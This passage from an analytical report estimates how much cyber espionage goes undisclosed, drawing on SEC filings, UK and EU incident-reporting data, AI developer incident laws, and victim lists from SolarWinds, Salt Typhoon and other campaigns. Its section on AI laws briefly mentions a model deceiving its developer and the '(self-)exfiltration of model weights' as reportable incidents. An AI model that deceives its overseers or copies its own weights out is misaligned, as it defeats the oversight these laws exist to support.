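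That leaves two state espionage cases among 26 companies, or about 8%. Adding F5 gives three, which is 10% of the 29 companies in the May 2026 tracker or 8% of the 36 in Block's data. Debevoise's breakdown by attacker ends in 2024, so there may be later cases besides F5.

The true share could be much higher, because 20 of the 26 companies didn't say who was responsible, and 20 reported that intruders accessed or took data. Bitkom's figure for affected German firms was 37%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if companies mostly file about incidents that are hard to hide. About 65% of the companies in Debevoise's count reported disrupted operations, though some caused part of the disruption themselves by shutting the attackers out. The median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days, while evidence of espionage may take months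 to assemble.

The Microsoft and HPE filings are also poor evidence that the rule compels companies to disclose espionage. Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate email on 12 January 2024 and filed a week later. HPE learned of its intrusion on 12 December 2023 and filed about six weeks later. Both companies reported no material impact on their operations, and neither had concluded that a material impact on its finances was likely. Under the advice Gerding gave four months later, such filings would normally go under Item 8.01, where disclosure is optional.

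In an exchange with SEC staff, AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if it had no material effects to describe, and the staff disagreed. Espionage may often fit AT&T's description in the first weeks, when the victim knows that someone has copied important files but can't yet point to any consequence. Gerding said that a company can judge an incident so significant that it is material before its impact is known, and should then file under Item 1.05 and add the impact later. But a company that would rather not file can still wait for an impact that may never become visible.

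### More attacks, more caution or more disclosure

Filings may rise because companies disclose incidents they would previously have hidden, because attackers break into more companies, or because companies file to protect themselves in case an incident later turns out to be material. A rise alone therefore doesn't show that companies have become more open.

The early filings fit the second explanation well, since so few of them identified a material impact. They were a nuisance for investors, which is why Gerding objected. But for counting compromises, a cautious filing about a real intrusion is as useful as a compulsory one if the intrusion would otherwise have stayed hidden. The filing adds no new case if the company would have issued a press release anyway or had to notify customers under state law. The test is therefore whether a larger share of detected compromises became public by any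 route.

Measuring that share requires a list of victims that doesn't depend on their own disclosures. Such a list exists for ransomware, because gangs run websites naming companies that refuse to pay. A researcher could take the publicly traded companies named on those sites before and after December 2023 and check how many had disclosed the attack themselves. Private companies named on the same sites would serve as a comparison group, since the rule doesn't apply to them.

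In an invented example, gangs name 50 listed companies before the rule and 10 of them disclose, a rate of 20%. After the rule, gangs name 100 and 30 disclose, a rate of 30%. Disclosures triple, but the rate rises by only 10 percentage points. If the rate among private companies rose from 10% to 14% over the same period, 4 of those 10 points would probably have occurred without the rule, leaving an effect of about 6 points. This estimate assumes that the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The researcher could check that assumption on earlier years, using annual reports and press reports from 2017 to 2022 as a baseline.

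The later start for smaller companies offers a second comparison. From December 2023 to mid-June 2024 the rule bound large companies but not small ones, so a jump in filings among large companies alone would be evidence that the rule caused it. Gerding's statement came less than four weeks before the rule reached small companies, so a researcher would have to count both items together to keep the statement from distorting the result. Even then, fewer than 60 companies filed in the first year, and splitting them by size and period would leave perhaps a dozen in each group, so a difference of three or four companies could easily be chance.

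Neither comparison is much use for estimating espionage, because spies don't publish lists of their victims and three known cases are too few to show a trend. It isn't even clear from the filings whether they reflect greater openness or the choices of a few large companies.

The rule can also reveal only a limited share of espionage. Suppose spies compromise 100 organisations, 30 of which are listed in the United States. If half of those 30 detect the intrusion, and a fifth of those that detect it judge it material, 3 must file. Stricter enforcement of the four-day deadline would not change that number. A broader reading of materiality that covered two-thirds of the detected cases would raise it to 10. The real shares for espionage are unknown, but the example shows why the number of required filings depends more on the judgement of materiality than on the deadline.

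### Share prices after a filing

Item 1.05 also gives researchers dated announcements from which to estimate the cost of disclosure. Block measured the change in share price from the last trading day before each filing to five trading days after it. Across 54 filings, share prices fell by an average of 3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%. An average fall this large would be unlikely if filings had no effect (*p* is about 0.01).

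The average differed by company size. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

Both figures need some caution. Block used raw price changes without subtracting overall market movement, so a general fall in share prices would be counted as part of the filing companies' losses. The 54 filings also come from only 36 companies, with UnitedHealth appearing three times. Block treats repeat filings by a company as separate incidents, but some are probably updates on the same one. If there were only 36 independent observations with the same average and spread, *p* would rise to about 0.03, which is still evidence of an effect, but weaker.

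Another problem with the split by size is that Block sorted companies by their market value when the data was collected, which could be long after the filing. A company whose shares kept falling after an attack could drop below $2 billion and end up in the small group as a result. This would exaggerate the difference, although it probably can't account for all of it.

If the figures are roughly right, large companies have little to fear from investors in the first week, which may help explain why Microsoft and HPE filed so readily. Small companies have good reason to worry. If disclosure costs a small company 7.49% of its value and the chance of exposure, *e*, is 5%, exposure would have to cost about 150% of that value before disclosure paid off. Shareholders can't lose more than 100%, so on these numbers a small company that cared only about its share price would always keep quiet.

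This somewhat overstates the incentive to stay silent, because part of the fall reflects damage from the attack, which investors may learn about from later results anyway. Espionage seldom causes damage that shows up so soon, so the first-week fall after an espionage filing might be smaller. There are too few such filings to estimate it separately.

Amir and colleagues found a fall of only 0.33% over three days when companies disclosed attacks themselves in 2010 to 2015. The larger fall under Item 1.05 might mean that the rule has made companies disclose serious attacks that managers used to hide, as the theory of selective disclosure predicts. The difference might equally come from the longer window, the unadjusted prices or the larger share of small companies in Block's data.

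### Enforcement and the rule's future

A duty to disclose affects a company's decision only if the company expects a penalty for ignoring it. As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Its penalties over cyber disclosures had concerned incidents from before the rule, including settlements with four technology companies attacked through the software supplier SolarWinds.

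In December 2024 the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million over a 2021 attack. Debevoise recounts that Flagstar had announced it had no evidence of access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' data. Cases like this give companies a clear reason to avoid false statements. They put less pressure on a company that has said nothing, and the regulator may never learn that there was anything to report.

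SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the rule in 2023. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the requirement to report incidents on Form 8-K, according to the online guide *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have amended Item 1.05 or proposed to do so, although it has been loosening other disclosure requirements. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) describes proposals on half-yearly reporting, the treatment of smaller companies, share offerings and climate disclosure. Later in the year the SEC (2026) announced a proposal on executive pay. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026) also opened a wider review of what companies must disclose, with comments due by April 2026. The cybersecurity suggestion in Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting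 Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* is to simplify Item 106, under which companies describe their security policies once a year.

If the SEC withdrew Item 1.05, companies could still report incidents under Item 8.01, as most of those that file already do. Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 in August 2026 to report that an intruder had reached three employees' computers and copied corporate information. But without a duty to report material incidents, companies would have less reason to file early as a precaution, so the number of voluntary reports might fall too.

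## Incidents reported to governments but not to the public

An Item 1.05 filing is public as soon as the company submits it. Most other reporting laws require an organisation to tell a regulator or a security agency, which normally keeps the report confidential. Such a law may not raise the disclosure rate, *s*, but it gives a government its own count of reported incidents.

Reports to an authority help outside analysts only if the authority publishes data from them. If it publishes a yearly total, an analyst can start from that count and use a smaller multiplier (5 instead of 20 in the earlier example). If it also publishes the type of attack, the analyst can separate espionage from ransomware.

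### What triggers a report

Suppose spies copy engineering drawings from an electricity company for a year without interrupting the supply. The company wouldn't have to report this under laws triggered by disruption or physical harm, or under personal-data laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US states' breach-notification laws. The SEC's rule leaves the company to judge whether the incident is material. Only laws triggered by loss of confidentiality or unauthorised access would reliably require a report.

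Under the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, operators of essential services such as water, energy, health and transport, along with some digital companies, must report an incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of their service (Lewis Silkin, 2025). *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey, gives the example of criminals who have got into a hospital's systems and are waiting before they lock staff out. The hospital has no duty to report the intrusion at that stage, and spies may never go on to disrupt anything.

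### Twenty-two requests for information

Operators send their NIS reports to a regulator for their sector, and the regulators send yearly summaries to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Freedom-of-information law applies to the regulators but not to GCHQ. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) therefore sent 22 requests to the regulators and related bodies in September 2025, asking what they had received in 2024. They had the answers by 20 November.

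| Sector | NIS reports in 2024 | Cyber incidents among them |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
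| Total | 103 | 30 |

Cyber incidents made up 29% of the reports. The rest had other causes, such as a power cut.

Some regulators also received reports of incidents that fell below the legal threshold. The health department in England received 54 reports, six of which met its threshold of one excess casualty or more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. One of the tests used by the Information Commissioner, who regulates digital service providers, is a loss of data confidentiality, integrity or authenticity that affects more than 15,000 UK users, so a digital provider could already have to report some espionage. Because thresholds differ this much, comparing sectors' counts is a poor way to tell which sector has more intrusions.

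Getting the data took persistence. Northern Ireland's finance department at first refused to release any figures. The transport department and the drinking-water inspectorate for England and Wales gave counts but wouldn't specify the types of attack, and the inspectorate cited national security. Operators also don't always report promptly. An earlier Scottish response listed 20 NIS reports for 2024, 11 of which reached the government more than 72 hours after the incident.

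### Did the regulations miss two-thirds?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helps organisations deal with serious attacks. In its 2024 reporting year it handled 430 incidents and rated 89 of them "highly significant" or "significant". Ali and Hicks compared those 89 with the 30 cyber incidents reported under NIS:

(89 − 30) / 89 = 66%

They infer that the regulations may fail to capture around two-thirds of the serious incidents known to the NCSC.

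The NCSC's year ran from September 2023 to August 2024, while the NIS figures cover calendar year 2024. The NCSC counted 204 such incidents in its following year, so the last months of 2024 were probably busier. If incidents were spread evenly within each reporting year, calendar year 2024 had about 127 of them (eight months at the earlier year's rate and four at the later year's), which raises the gap to 76%. Ali and Hicks also expect the true gap to be larger because of this mismatch in periods.

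The scopes differ more, which affects what the gap means. The NCSC also helps government bodies and large companies that the NIS Regulations don't cover, and it learns of incidents from sources other than victims' reports. Suppose only 40 of the 89 incidents hit regulated operators, and only 25 of those disrupted a service. The operators would then have had 25 incidents to report, and the other 64 would be missing because the law didn't require anyone to report them. "Two-thirds missed" can describe how little the law covers, but it is not the share of operators who broke the law.

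The subtraction is also correct only if all 30 reported incidents are among the NCSC's 89. One of the 30 was an infected plug-in on a Scottish health board's website, which added links to adult content and a program that mined cryptocurrency. The NCSC is unlikely to have rated that nationally significant. If only 12 of the 30 were on the NCSC's list, 77 of the 89, or 87%, would have gone unreported under the regulations.

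The two counts may also use different units. Five of the 30 Scottish reports came from health boards hit by a single breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik, so the reports describe at most 26 separate events. None of Northern Ireland's eight cyber incidents was a direct attack on the organisation that reported it, which suggests that suppliers were involved there too.

Only a case-by-case comparison of the two lists could show how many reportable incidents went unreported, and the NCSC doesn't publish its list. Two-thirds is a reasonable first guess at the gap between two official counts, but I would not turn it into a multiplier of three for British compromises. Both counts leave out undetected incidents.

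### Espionage in the two kinds of record

Ali and Hicks also examined what governments choose to publish. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners issue advisories that describe how particular attackers work. Of 17 advisories published in 2024, 14 concerned real attacks, of which five were about espionage, five about ransomware and four about other things.

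In English healthcare, by contrast, all five qualifying cyber reports involved ransomware. Across Great Britain, Ali and Hicks estimate that ransomware caused between 83% and 92% of the cyber incidents reported in healthcare, but their estimate is based on 12 reports, five of which concern the SMS-Teknik breach.

Neither share estimates what proportion of all intrusions are espionage. An advisory usually covers a campaign that may have many victims, and agencies choose the campaigns they want defenders to know about. The healthcare reports cover only incidents that met a threshold for harm to patients, which quietly copying medical research would not meet. Even if espionage were common in English hospitals, these reports would probably include almost none of it.

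The NIS data may include some espionage, because the answers describe the attack in only 16 of the 30 cases. None of the 16 clearly involves spying, though a few descriptions leave the motive unclear. The zero for energy is not evidence that spies stayed away from British power companies, because spying that doesn't interrupt the power supply doesn't trigger a report.

The NCSC sees far more state activity than these reports suggest. According to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*, it managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026 and could link about 75% of them to hostile states. That would be at least 150 cases, some of which were probably sabotage or preparation for it. Little beyond the percentage is public. A House of Lords committee complained in November 2026 that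 people lack a full picture of how often Russia, China and Iran attack the country, as Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

### New duties for critical infrastructure

Britain, the EU and the United States are all moving from reporting rules based on disruption towards rules that can cover intrusions that disrupt nothing. The three laws stood as follows in early December 2026.

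| Law | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Public counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Significant impact, which can include compromised user data | 24 hours, full report in 72 | Reporting clause requires none |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report within a month of the 72-hour one | Aggregates go to an EU agency, with no duty to publish each one |
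| US CIRCIA | Final rule under White House review | In the draft, substantial loss of confidentiality, among others | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Quarterly, anonymised |

The British bill went back to the House of Commons on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if it passes, organisations may not have to comply for some time, because many of the reforms need secondary legislation before they take effect, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

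The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as first introduced, would broaden the definition of an incident. At present an event must have an actual adverse effect on the security of a system. Under the bill, the event would only need to be capable of having one. But an operator of an essential service would have to report an incident only if its impact is significant or likely to be. In judging the impact, the operator must consider the disruption, the number of users affected, the duration, the area affected, and whether the intruder compromised data relating to users.

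That list doesn't include the company's own secrets. The theft of customer records from the electricity company counts towards significance, but if spies take engineering drawings, the company can reasonably argue that no user was affected and the supply never stopped. The long duration would count in favour of reporting, but might not be enough alone. The test for data centres is broader, because it includes incidents that could have had a significant impact even if they didn't.

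A report under the bill would go to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time. Data centres and some digital companies would also have to tell customers who are likely to have been harmed by the incident, and those customers could make it public. Regulators could inform the public, or order an operator to do so, if they thought public awareness was necessary or in the public interest. They would have to consult the operator first and leave out anything that might harm its security.

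Each regulator would send GCHQ the number and nature of the incidents by 1 July every year. The reporting clause doesn't require anyone to publish those figures, and Ali and Hicks note that researchers would still have to ask the regulators one by one. Researchers could answer most of their questions from a single published table of attack types by sector. National totals would be less likely than small regional ones to identify a victim.

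The EU's NIS2 Directive replaced the older EU law that the British regulations are based on. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many were late. An incident counts as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. For cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital companies, theft of the company's trade secrets also counts under a 2024 implementing regulation, even if nothing stops working. This is the clearest provision on economic espionage in any of these laws.

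National authorities send anonymised totals to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, every three months. The directive doesn't require ENISA to publish each set, but there is a yearly EU-wide report. The 2024 report, which still covered incidents reported under the older law, attributed 51% of incidents to system failures and 37% to malicious actions. As Ali and Hicks point out, it didn't break incidents down by type of attack, so nobody can get a figure for espionage from it.

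In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to write the detailed rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

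The draft rule would cover a good deal of espionage, including substantial losses of confidentiality and unauthorised access through a supplier or cloud provider. The 72-hour reporting period would start when the organisation reasonably believes that such an incident has occurred. The act exempts individual reports from freedom-of-information requests but requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. If those findings include counts by type of attack, they could become the best official data series for estimating undisclosed espionage. According to Mascellino, many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, and the final version may cover less than the draft.

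### Duties aimed at AI developers

A spy who breaks into an AI developer may want a model's weights, the numbers set during training that let whoever has them run a copy of the model. The developer's research secrets, such as training methods and unpublished results, may be just as valuable. Laws written for AI developers mostly define an incident by the harm an AI system causes, so they deal poorly with theft from the developer.

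California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. A developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its weights if nobody is hurt.

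The other three categories don't close this gap. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A risk is catastrophic if a model's actions, or its help to someone, could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A human spy copying weights worth $1 billion doesn't meet that test, because the model didn't contribute to the loss. The list doesn't include research secrets. The law requires developers to report deception before anyone is injured, but it doesn't require the same early warning for theft.

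New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft by a hostile state could have met that test even if nobody was injured. The governor then negotiated amendments to bring the act closer to California's, and the amended act appears to have adopted California's definition, including its requirement of death or injury.

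Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. If its definition of an incident follows California's too, developers would not have to report a quiet theft of weights there either. An auditor might still find such a theft, but only if the developer had detected and recorded it.

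The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Signatories should send a first report within five days of becoming aware of such a breach, even if nobody was injured.

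It is not entirely clear how far this extends. The code covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. That wording fits a spy copying a file less well than a model copying itself out or helping an attacker. But the brackets around "self" suggest that the drafters also meant theft by outsiders. The code less clearly covers stolen research secrets, unless the intruders used the company's own model to find them. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

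General cybersecurity law may require companies to report thefts that AI laws don't cover. In the EU, a developer that counts as a cloud provider could have to report stolen trade secrets under NIS2. In the US, the draft CIRCIA rule covers the information technology sector, so it would probably apply to a large AI developer. The theft of trade secrets could be reportable under that rule as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

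Britain has no comparable duty yet. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own systems (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). An amendment to the cyber bill followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later legislation will set out the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspectors could in principle learn of a theft that a developer had kept quiet, though the minister's statement was mainly about AI-enabled attacks and systems that act beyond their instructions.

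The first aggregate report from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, and another must follow every year. The office has to anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will also report annually. The AI Act's incident-reporting article doesn't require the AI Office to publish any counts. If California's first report lists no stolen weights, that won't rule out thefts that injured nobody.

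## Measuring silence where the victims are known from elsewhere

Investigators can sometimes identify a spy group's victims without the victims' help, for example by reading the group's traffic or by finding other victims while investigating one intrusion. A researcher with a list of these victims can count how many told the public themselves, which is the most direct way to measure the disclosure rate, *s*.

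### The estimator and its main bias

If outsiders identify *n* victims and *x* of them disclosed the intrusion themselves, then

estimated *s* = *x* / *n*

The meaning of *x*/*n* depends on when the count is made. Early on, some victims don't know about the intrusion, so the ratio estimates *d* × *s*. Once the authorities have notified every victim, *d* is one and the ratio estimates *s* alone. Later, newspapers start to name victims. A company that confirms an intrusion because a reporter asks might otherwise have said nothing, so those confirmations need to be counted separately.

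Most lists are short, so the estimate needs a confidence interval that works for small numbers. The usual choice is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its upper limit is the value of *s* at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower limit is the value at which a count as high would have that probability. If no victim spoke, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves

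(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.025

If every known victim stayed silent, the upper limit on the disclosure rate is 71% for three victims, 34% for nine and 3.6% for a hundred. The calculation assumes that victims decide independently. But victims of the same campaign may share lawyers and investigators, and one announcement makes the next easier, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The main bias is that researchers can study only campaigns that came to light. Suppose each victim independently has a 5% chance of disclosing the intrusion, and a campaign becomes known only if at least one does. The chance of a campaign becoming known is then 5% with one victim, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100, so most small campaigns are missing from the data. The estimated disclosure rate is also too high. In known campaigns with 20 victims, an average of 7.8% of victims will have disclosed, because the campaigns in which all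 20 stayed silent are excluded. Leaving out the victim that broke the news overcorrects, lowering the estimate to 2.9%.

Campaigns that a government uncovers do not have this problem. But the government decides which of them to publicise, and it may prefer cases whose victims cooperate.

### Operation Aurora

Google detected an intrusion from China in mid-December 2009 and announced it on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (Google, 2010). It reported that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. In March, Google (2010) described more than twenty other US companies as victims.

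Google's disclosure created the sample, so Google doesn't belong in the count. That leaves at least 20 other companies that Google identified as victims. Google didn't publish their names, so a researcher who finds another company announcing an intrusion in early 2010 can't be sure it was one of them, and can't reliably count the disclosures. If all 20 had stayed silent, the upper limit for *s* would be 17%, and each one that came forward would raise the estimate of *s* by five percentage points.

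### The 2014 indictment

On 19 May 2014 the US government unsealed charges against five Chinese military officers. MIT Technology Review's *Cyber-Espionage Nightmare* (2015) places them in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The Justice Department listed six victims for the years 2006 to 2014: Westinghouse, US Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, the US subsidiaries of the German firm SolarWorld, and the United Steelworkers union.

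Claims Journal (2014) reported that week that Alcoa, Allegheny and US Steel, all US public companies, had not told investors about the thefts. Alcoa and Allegheny replied that the thefts weren't material, so they had no duty to disclose them, but the attorney general called the loss significant.

The disclosure rate is therefore 0 of 3, with an interval from 0% to 71%. Even if half of all such victims told their investors, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none in a sample of three had done so. The other three victims had no comparable duty to US investors, and it isn't clear whether they had said anything in public.

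The sample is also a small part of a much larger group of victims. The agent who led the case said that the same officers had hacked hundreds of other US companies, according to TribLIVE's *FBI investigator*. The indictment concentrated on victims around Pittsburgh, where that agent was based. Prosecutors also need evidence from a victim's own systems, so the companies they named may have been more willing than most to talk to the authorities, even if they were evidently reluctant to tell shareholders.

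### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, disclosed its own intrusion on 8 December, on its blog and in a filing with the SEC. SolarWinds filed its first report on 14 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *The SEC Is Not a Data Breach Agency* (2020).

Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the backdoored updates, but the spies made further use of the backdoor against only a few of them. In CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, the interviewer cites a White House figure of about 100 private-sector organisations and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds puts the number of customers hacked through the backdoor at fewer than 100. Using 18,000 as the number of compromises would make any estimated disclosure rate far too low.

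*Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America* (Bing, Prentice and Menn, 2021) reported that by September 2021 the public knew the names of only about two dozen affected firms. Some had come forward and outsiders had named others, so at most about 24 had disclosed the intrusion themselves. Dividing by 100 gives a maximum disclosure rate of about 24%.

The same 24% is also an estimate of the publicity probability, *q*, with an interval from 16% to 34%. It applies only to victims of a campaign that had already become famous. An analyst could multiply the number of publicly known SolarWinds victims by about four to estimate that campaign's total, but the result would not include victims of campaigns that nobody has discovered.

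A second list of victims came from the spies' traffic. The backdoor sent out the coded name of each victim's internal network inside the look-ups that computers use to find internet addresses. Other researchers had collected and published many of these look-ups. The Swedish security firm Netresec decoded them and found a flag that marked the victims the spies had selected for a second stage. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* lists 23 such networks, which belong to 22 organisations because two are Cisco's. Several of the organisations are public bodies. Netresec estimates that 99.5% of the installed backdoors never reached the second stage. The remaining 0.5% of 18,000 would be 90, close to the White House and SolarWinds figures.

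Netresec marks eight of the 22 organisations as confirmed, but doesn't say who confirmed them. An early copy of the post, by Hjelmvik (2021), praises four organisations for announcing that they had been targets. Of these, only Palo Alto Networks is clearly on the list, though Microsoft probably is too. (A later version also praises the security firm Fidelis, which may have spoken only after Netresec began contacting victims.) Between one and nine of the 22 (5% to 41%) had therefore gone public on their own. The highest figure counts Microsoft and assumes that all eight confirmed victims volunteered the information.

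Netresec spent the week before publication contacting the organisations and understood that many already knew they were victims. Those organisations knew about the intrusion but had not disclosed it.

The SEC then tried to get the remaining companies to disclose. In June 2021 its staff wrote to companies that might have been affected by the attack and offered not to recommend enforcement action if they explained what had happened. To qualify, a company first had to correct any earlier failure to make a required disclosure (SEC, 2021). The law firm Skadden (2021) advised clients that a company was ineligible if it had learned of the attack before September 2020. Bing and colleagues report that the SEC sent the letters to hundreds of companies and wrote again in August to those that hadn't answered.

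The reporters also read scores of SEC filings that mentioned SolarWinds. Most cited it only as an example of what might one day happen to the company. Unisys and Check Point also wrote in general terms, although they knew the spies had reached them. In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast about $1 million each or slightly less, over their disclosures, according to the press release reposted by Dissent (2024) in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* distinguishes Unisys and Check Point, which described the risk as hypothetical, from Avaya and Mimecast, which disclosed a breach but left out important details.

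Two of the four companies had disclosed something, but 50% isn't a usable disclosure rate, because the SEC picked these companies for the faults in their disclosures. The cases show that a researcher has to decide in advance what counts as disclosure. A rule that accepts any admission of a breach would count Avaya and Mimecast, but a stricter rule might count none of the four.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into telecoms companies and collected phone records, including those of US presidential candidates. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* named AT&T and Verizon among the victims. The Associated Press (2024) reported that a White House official confirmed a ninth US telecoms victim on 27 December, up from eight earlier that month. Officials didn't publish the nine names.

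AT&T, Verizon and Lumen confirmed the intrusions only after press reports had named them. Verizon told Lyons, a reporter for *The Register*, that it had contained the incident, and Lumen said it had found no evidence that the spies reached customer data. Lyons reported that Charter, Consolidated and Windstream all declined to comment when the *Wall Street Journal* named them as further victims in January 2025.

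T-Mobile is harder to classify. It disclosed suspicious behaviour on its routers and said it had expelled the attackers early (Fortune, 2024). It might count as a volunteer, although reporters were already asking every large carrier about the campaign. Nearly two years later, the public learned that T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues had expelled the attackers, after months of searching, by cutting the cable of a compromised system at a data centre near Seattle (SC Media, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026). T-Mobile had a success to report, so its openness fits the theory that companies mostly disclose milder attacks.

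If AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile were all among the nine, at most one disclosed its intrusion unprompted, and three or four eventually confirmed theirs. The satellite company Viasat discovered its intrusion in early 2025 and worked with the government, but the public learned of it only in June, when Bloomberg's sources named the company, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The number of victims kept growing. *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (Axios, 2024) cites a report of up to 80 telecoms and internet providers. *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies* (Whittaker, 2025) reports the FBI's August 2025 count, which again did not name the companies. If only the four carriers had confirmed intrusions, they would make up 44% of nine victims, 5% of 80 or 2% of 200. An estimate of that share made in December 2024 would have been about twenty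 times too high for the whole campaign, because the first victims to become known were well-known companies that reporters had every reason to pursue.

### Four campaigns compared

The table separates companies that disclosed an intrusion unprompted from those that confirmed one only after others had named them. Where the count is uncertain, the interval runs from the lower limit for the smallest possible count to the upper limit for the largest.

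| Case | Victims | Identified by | Came forward | Disclosure rate (95% interval) | Confirmed after being named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, companies other than Google | At least 20 | Google | | | |
| 2014 indictment, US public companies | 3 | Justice Department | 0 | 0% (0–71%) | 2, calling the thefts immaterial |
| SolarWinds, private sector | About 100 | White House | At most 24 | At most 24% (0–34%) | |
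| SolarWinds, second-stage targets | 22 | Netresec | 1 to 9 | 5–41% (0–64%) | |
| Salt Typhoon, first US telecoms companies | 9 | White House | 0 or 1 | 0–11% (0–48%) | 3 or 4 |

The two SolarWinds rows overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. No row rules out a disclosure rate of 5% or 20%, so the number of detected compromises could be 20 times the number disclosed or only 5 times. A rate above about a third would be hard to reconcile with the private-sector figures for SolarWinds.

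All the campaigns in the table had become public, and most of the victims knew that their government was aware of the intrusion. Those companies had more reason to disclose it than a company that has found a spy by itself and told nobody. The disclosure rate for campaigns that have not become public is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Researchers on corporate fraud have a similar problem, because they see only the frauds that somebody catches. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest without a list of offenders. It uses the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. Scrutiny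 of other companies increased less.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They excluded frauds that began later because managers who knew about the extra scrutiny might have behaved better.

Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *c* the normal chance that a fraud comes to light. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then

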